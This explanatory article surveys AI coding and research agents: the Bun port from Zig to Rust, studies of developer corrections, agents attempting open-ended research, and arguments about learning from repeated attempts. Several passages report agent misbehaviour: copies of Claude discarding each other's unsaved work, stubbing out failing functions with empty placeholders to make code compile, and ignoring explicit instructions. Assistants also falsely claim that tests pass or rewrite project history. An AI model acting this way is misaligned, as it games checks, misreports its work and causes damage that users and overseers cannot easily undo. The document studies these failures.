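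About 50 scripted loops of this kind ran over the 11 days, with one engineer watching them. Much of what made them work existed before Claude started.

| Source | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| The Zig program | An answer to almost every question about what the Rust version should do |
| The test suite | More than a million automatic checks per platform. They were in TypeScript, so they also worked on the Rust version |
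| The Rust compiler | A precise list of errors to fix |
| Sumner | The decision to port, the overall plan, the design of the loops, changes to them when something went wrong, and the decision to merge |
| Claude | The Rust code, the reviews and the fixes, and much of the written guide |

The port shows that a model can complete a very large amount of well-specified work. It's much weaker evidence that a model can decide what a program should do, because the Zig version already defined that.

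Sumner wrote little of the code, but he contributed more than that suggests by noticing problems and deciding what the system should learn from them. Two minutes into the full translation, some copies of Claude began running commands that set aside or discarded the others' unsaved work. He had Claude add a ban on those commands to the loop's instructions. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, the copies replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He responded with a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. In both cases the system behaved better afterwards, and the lesson stayed in its instructions.

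Even a million checks missed some bugs. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. One bug came from a safety check that contained the code for adding a file to a list. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but the Rust equivalent is removed, with the code inside it, from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list in that version, though the developers' version still worked.

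Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but nobody tested that. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found some outside evidence that the result is in use when he searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

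### What users correct

Most people who ask a coding assistant for something can't give it a finished program to copy. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the assistant in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. The assistant stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. About 59% of the code assistants wrote ended up in the saved version of the program, and users chose not to keep most of the rest.

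Some corrections don't indicate failure. The researchers also count it as a correction when a user supplies missing information or changes the approach, which happens between colleagues too. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success. But the collection leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned completely, so the true success rate is probably lower. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

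Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what the complaints were about. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something the assistant had done. Some of these sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. These were the four most common problems, with invented examples from the date bug:

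| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | The user asks for changes to the invoice code only, and the assistant edits the reminder code too |
| Misread the request | 27% | The user wants British dates read correctly, and the assistant changes how they look on the screen |
| Reported its own work wrongly | 23% | The assistant announces that all the tests pass without having run the American one |
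| Wrote faulty code | 18% | The assistant swaps the day and month for every customer |

An episode could involve several of these. Ordinary tests catch faulty code well, but they usually can't detect edits to a file the assistant had been told to leave alone. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per turn fell, but violated instructions and wrong reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the rewards developers use in training may favour working code because it's easier to measure. That would explain the change well, but the mix of products and users also changed over the period.

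The logs showed how the problem ended in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the assistant fixed the problem after the user objected, and in only 3% it did so without prompting. But an episode counted only if a developer complained, so the 3% leaves out mistakes that the assistant noticed and fixed before anyone objected.

In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, but 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work. Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that they intervene mainly when an assistant departs from the purpose, scope or direction of the task.

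### Research without an automatic check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work for which no test suite exists. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference: how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what the model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, specialised chips and the open web to write a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

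The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders liked the agents' starting ideas, which resembled the graders' own early ideas, but the agents went wrong by dropping them after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the detection question, the other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

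A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, and they finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. A second run on the detection question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also failed to produce a new contribution, though it used all $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for larger experiments.

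Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the drafts, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agents fell short of a person. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. More capable models have come out since.

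Money and supervision, as well as the tests, may explain the difference between Bun and the two papers. Sumner had 55 times as much money to spend on the model, and he watched for bad habits and changed the process when he saw them. The research agents had a habit that looks similar, adding caveats where they needed better experiments, and nobody stopped it. An experiment with a researcher in Sumner's role could show how much of the difference was due to supervision.

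### The argument from repeatable attempts

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a reason to expect such gaps to last. His argument has three premises:

- Training by trial needs many attempts at the same task, each from an identical starting point.
- Much valuable work doesn't allow this, and its results come late and are hard to interpret.
- Practice on repeatable tasks won't be enough to teach the skills this other work needs.

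He concludes that AI will have to learn more from each experience, including those after release. He considers the last premise an open question that only further training can settle.

The value of repeated attempts is easy to show with numbers. Suppose a model succeeds at easy tasks 90% of the time and at hard ones 10% of the time. If it can repeat each task, training compares each result with the average for that task. If it gets only one try at each, the simplest comparison is with the average over all tasks, which is 50%:

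```
                            success on easy task    failure on hard task
average for that task         1 − 0.9 = +0.1          0 − 0.1 = −0.1
average for all tasks         1 − 0.5 = +0.5          0 − 0.5 = −0.5
```

If the model tries each task only once, training strongly reinforces whatever it happened to do on an easy task, even though most of that had nothing to do with its success. Training a second network to predict each task's difficulty would remove some of this noise.

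Training doesn't strictly require repeated attempts at the same task, though. Cursor trained Tab on real programmers' reactions to its suggestions, without seeing how the same programmer would have reacted to a different suggestion in the same situation. Tab had so many users that the noise largely averaged out. The first premise is therefore more convincing as the claim that training needs either repeated attempts or a very large number of different ones. Few kinds of work offer as many attempts as Tab does.

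### Computer use

Patel's main example is computer use, meaning tasks such as ordering a product or filing taxes through ordinary websites and programs. He says it has progressed much more slowly than coding, even though it's easy to check whether an order went through. He says this is because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase on its site. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but he says this still takes a lot of human labour.

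Other possible causes he mentions are that models see much less high-quality material combining text with images in pretraining, and that video fills up the context quickly. To separate these causes from the lack of repeats, researchers could give a model unlimited practice on accurate copies of websites and see whether it caught up with coding. The early-experience experiments are a small step towards this, because WebArena-Lite runs on self-hosted copies of websites. An 8-billion-weight model rarely succeeded there, so copies evidently don't guarantee quick progress. But the model was small and the method didn't involve repeated scored attempts, so a large model with far more practice might do much better.

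Even if developers solve computer use this way, Patel's wider point could still hold, because it isn't obvious how anyone could copy an election the way they can copy a shopping site.

### When the result comes late

Winning court cases is one of Patel's examples of work with slow feedback. Suppose a new way of presenting a certain kind of claim raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, a law firm would need this many cases:

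```
cases per approach ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05²  ≈  1,560
```

That makes about 3,100 cases for the old and new approaches together. Cursor can start that many coding attempts in about six seconds. The law firm might need decades to reach that number, and the law would have changed in that time.

Human lawyers improve without handling 3,100 similar cases. They learn from a judge's questions, the written reasons for a decision and a senior colleague's comments, all of which contain much more information than whether they won. A model can read the same written reasons, so feedback is available, but training with a score makes poor use of it.

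The research experiment is discouraging on the separate question of whether models can use written reasons well while they work. The agents failed to act on the most important criticism of their drafts, even though they received detailed feedback within hours.

It may be possible to train this ability. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could score research for reinforcement learning. Their reviewer rejected both papers, as the experts did. However, a reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts, so someone would have to check that theirs recognises good papers before using it for training.

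### Does practice on code carry over?

Optimists think models don't need to practise every job. With enough varied training, they might acquire a general ability to plan, notice mistakes and pick up new skills within a session. A model with that ability could learn legal or political work on the job, as a capable new employee does. Patel describes this as the AI companies' main research bet and says it has clearly worked so far in coding, where models are handling longer and more ambitious tasks.

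Training on code can make a model better at other tasks. Absolute Zero's Python puzzles and Wei and colleagues' software repairs both improved models' mathematics, but the repairs hardly changed the model's general knowledge. Mathematics, like programming, has exact answers, and none of these tests involved slow or ambiguous feedback. The Qwen team also found that transfer can be weak even from one coding harness to another.

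GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that learning within a session has improved too. They are probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, because the player has to discover the rules for itself. But the player sees the result of each action at once. Kirgis and colleagues cite a less encouraging test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which earlier models played a complex board game 30 times. The models could write down what they learned after each game, but they still didn't improve.

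Better coding could also help by letting models build the missing practice environments. Patel accepts that computer use would improve quickly once AI could copy websites faithfully, and adds that rebuilding whole applications would itself be good coding practice. The Bun port makes this more plausible, since Claude reproduced a very large program, but Claude had the source code and the tests. Someone copying a shopping site from the outside would have neither, and would have to work out the rules for refunds or stock by using the site.

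People are harder to copy than websites, and even coding stops being fully repeatable once a user takes part. A recorded user might tell the assistant not to save its changes yet, but that reply makes no sense if a new assistant hasn't tried to save anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this with a simulated user. A language model reads the recording and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to bring it up. The simulated user then objects to an early save only if the new assistant makes one.

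Their score combines the share of the user's goals that the assistant met with the number of messages the user had to send after the opening request:

```
score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)
```

If the real user sent four messages and the simulated user had to send nine, an assistant that met 80% of the goals would score 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4. The score penalizes the extra messages, which ordinary tests miss.

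The researchers tried the simulated user on 89 real sessions, each time with one assistant instructed to avoid whatever the real user had objected to and another instructed to repeat it. The careful assistant did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, so the simulated user could tell them apart more often than chance. But its replies scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and in about half of its conversations it asked for extra work the real user had never requested, such as running the checks again. The researchers used the simulated user to compare assistants, but an assistant trained with it might learn to do such extra work unasked, which is one of the things real users complain about.
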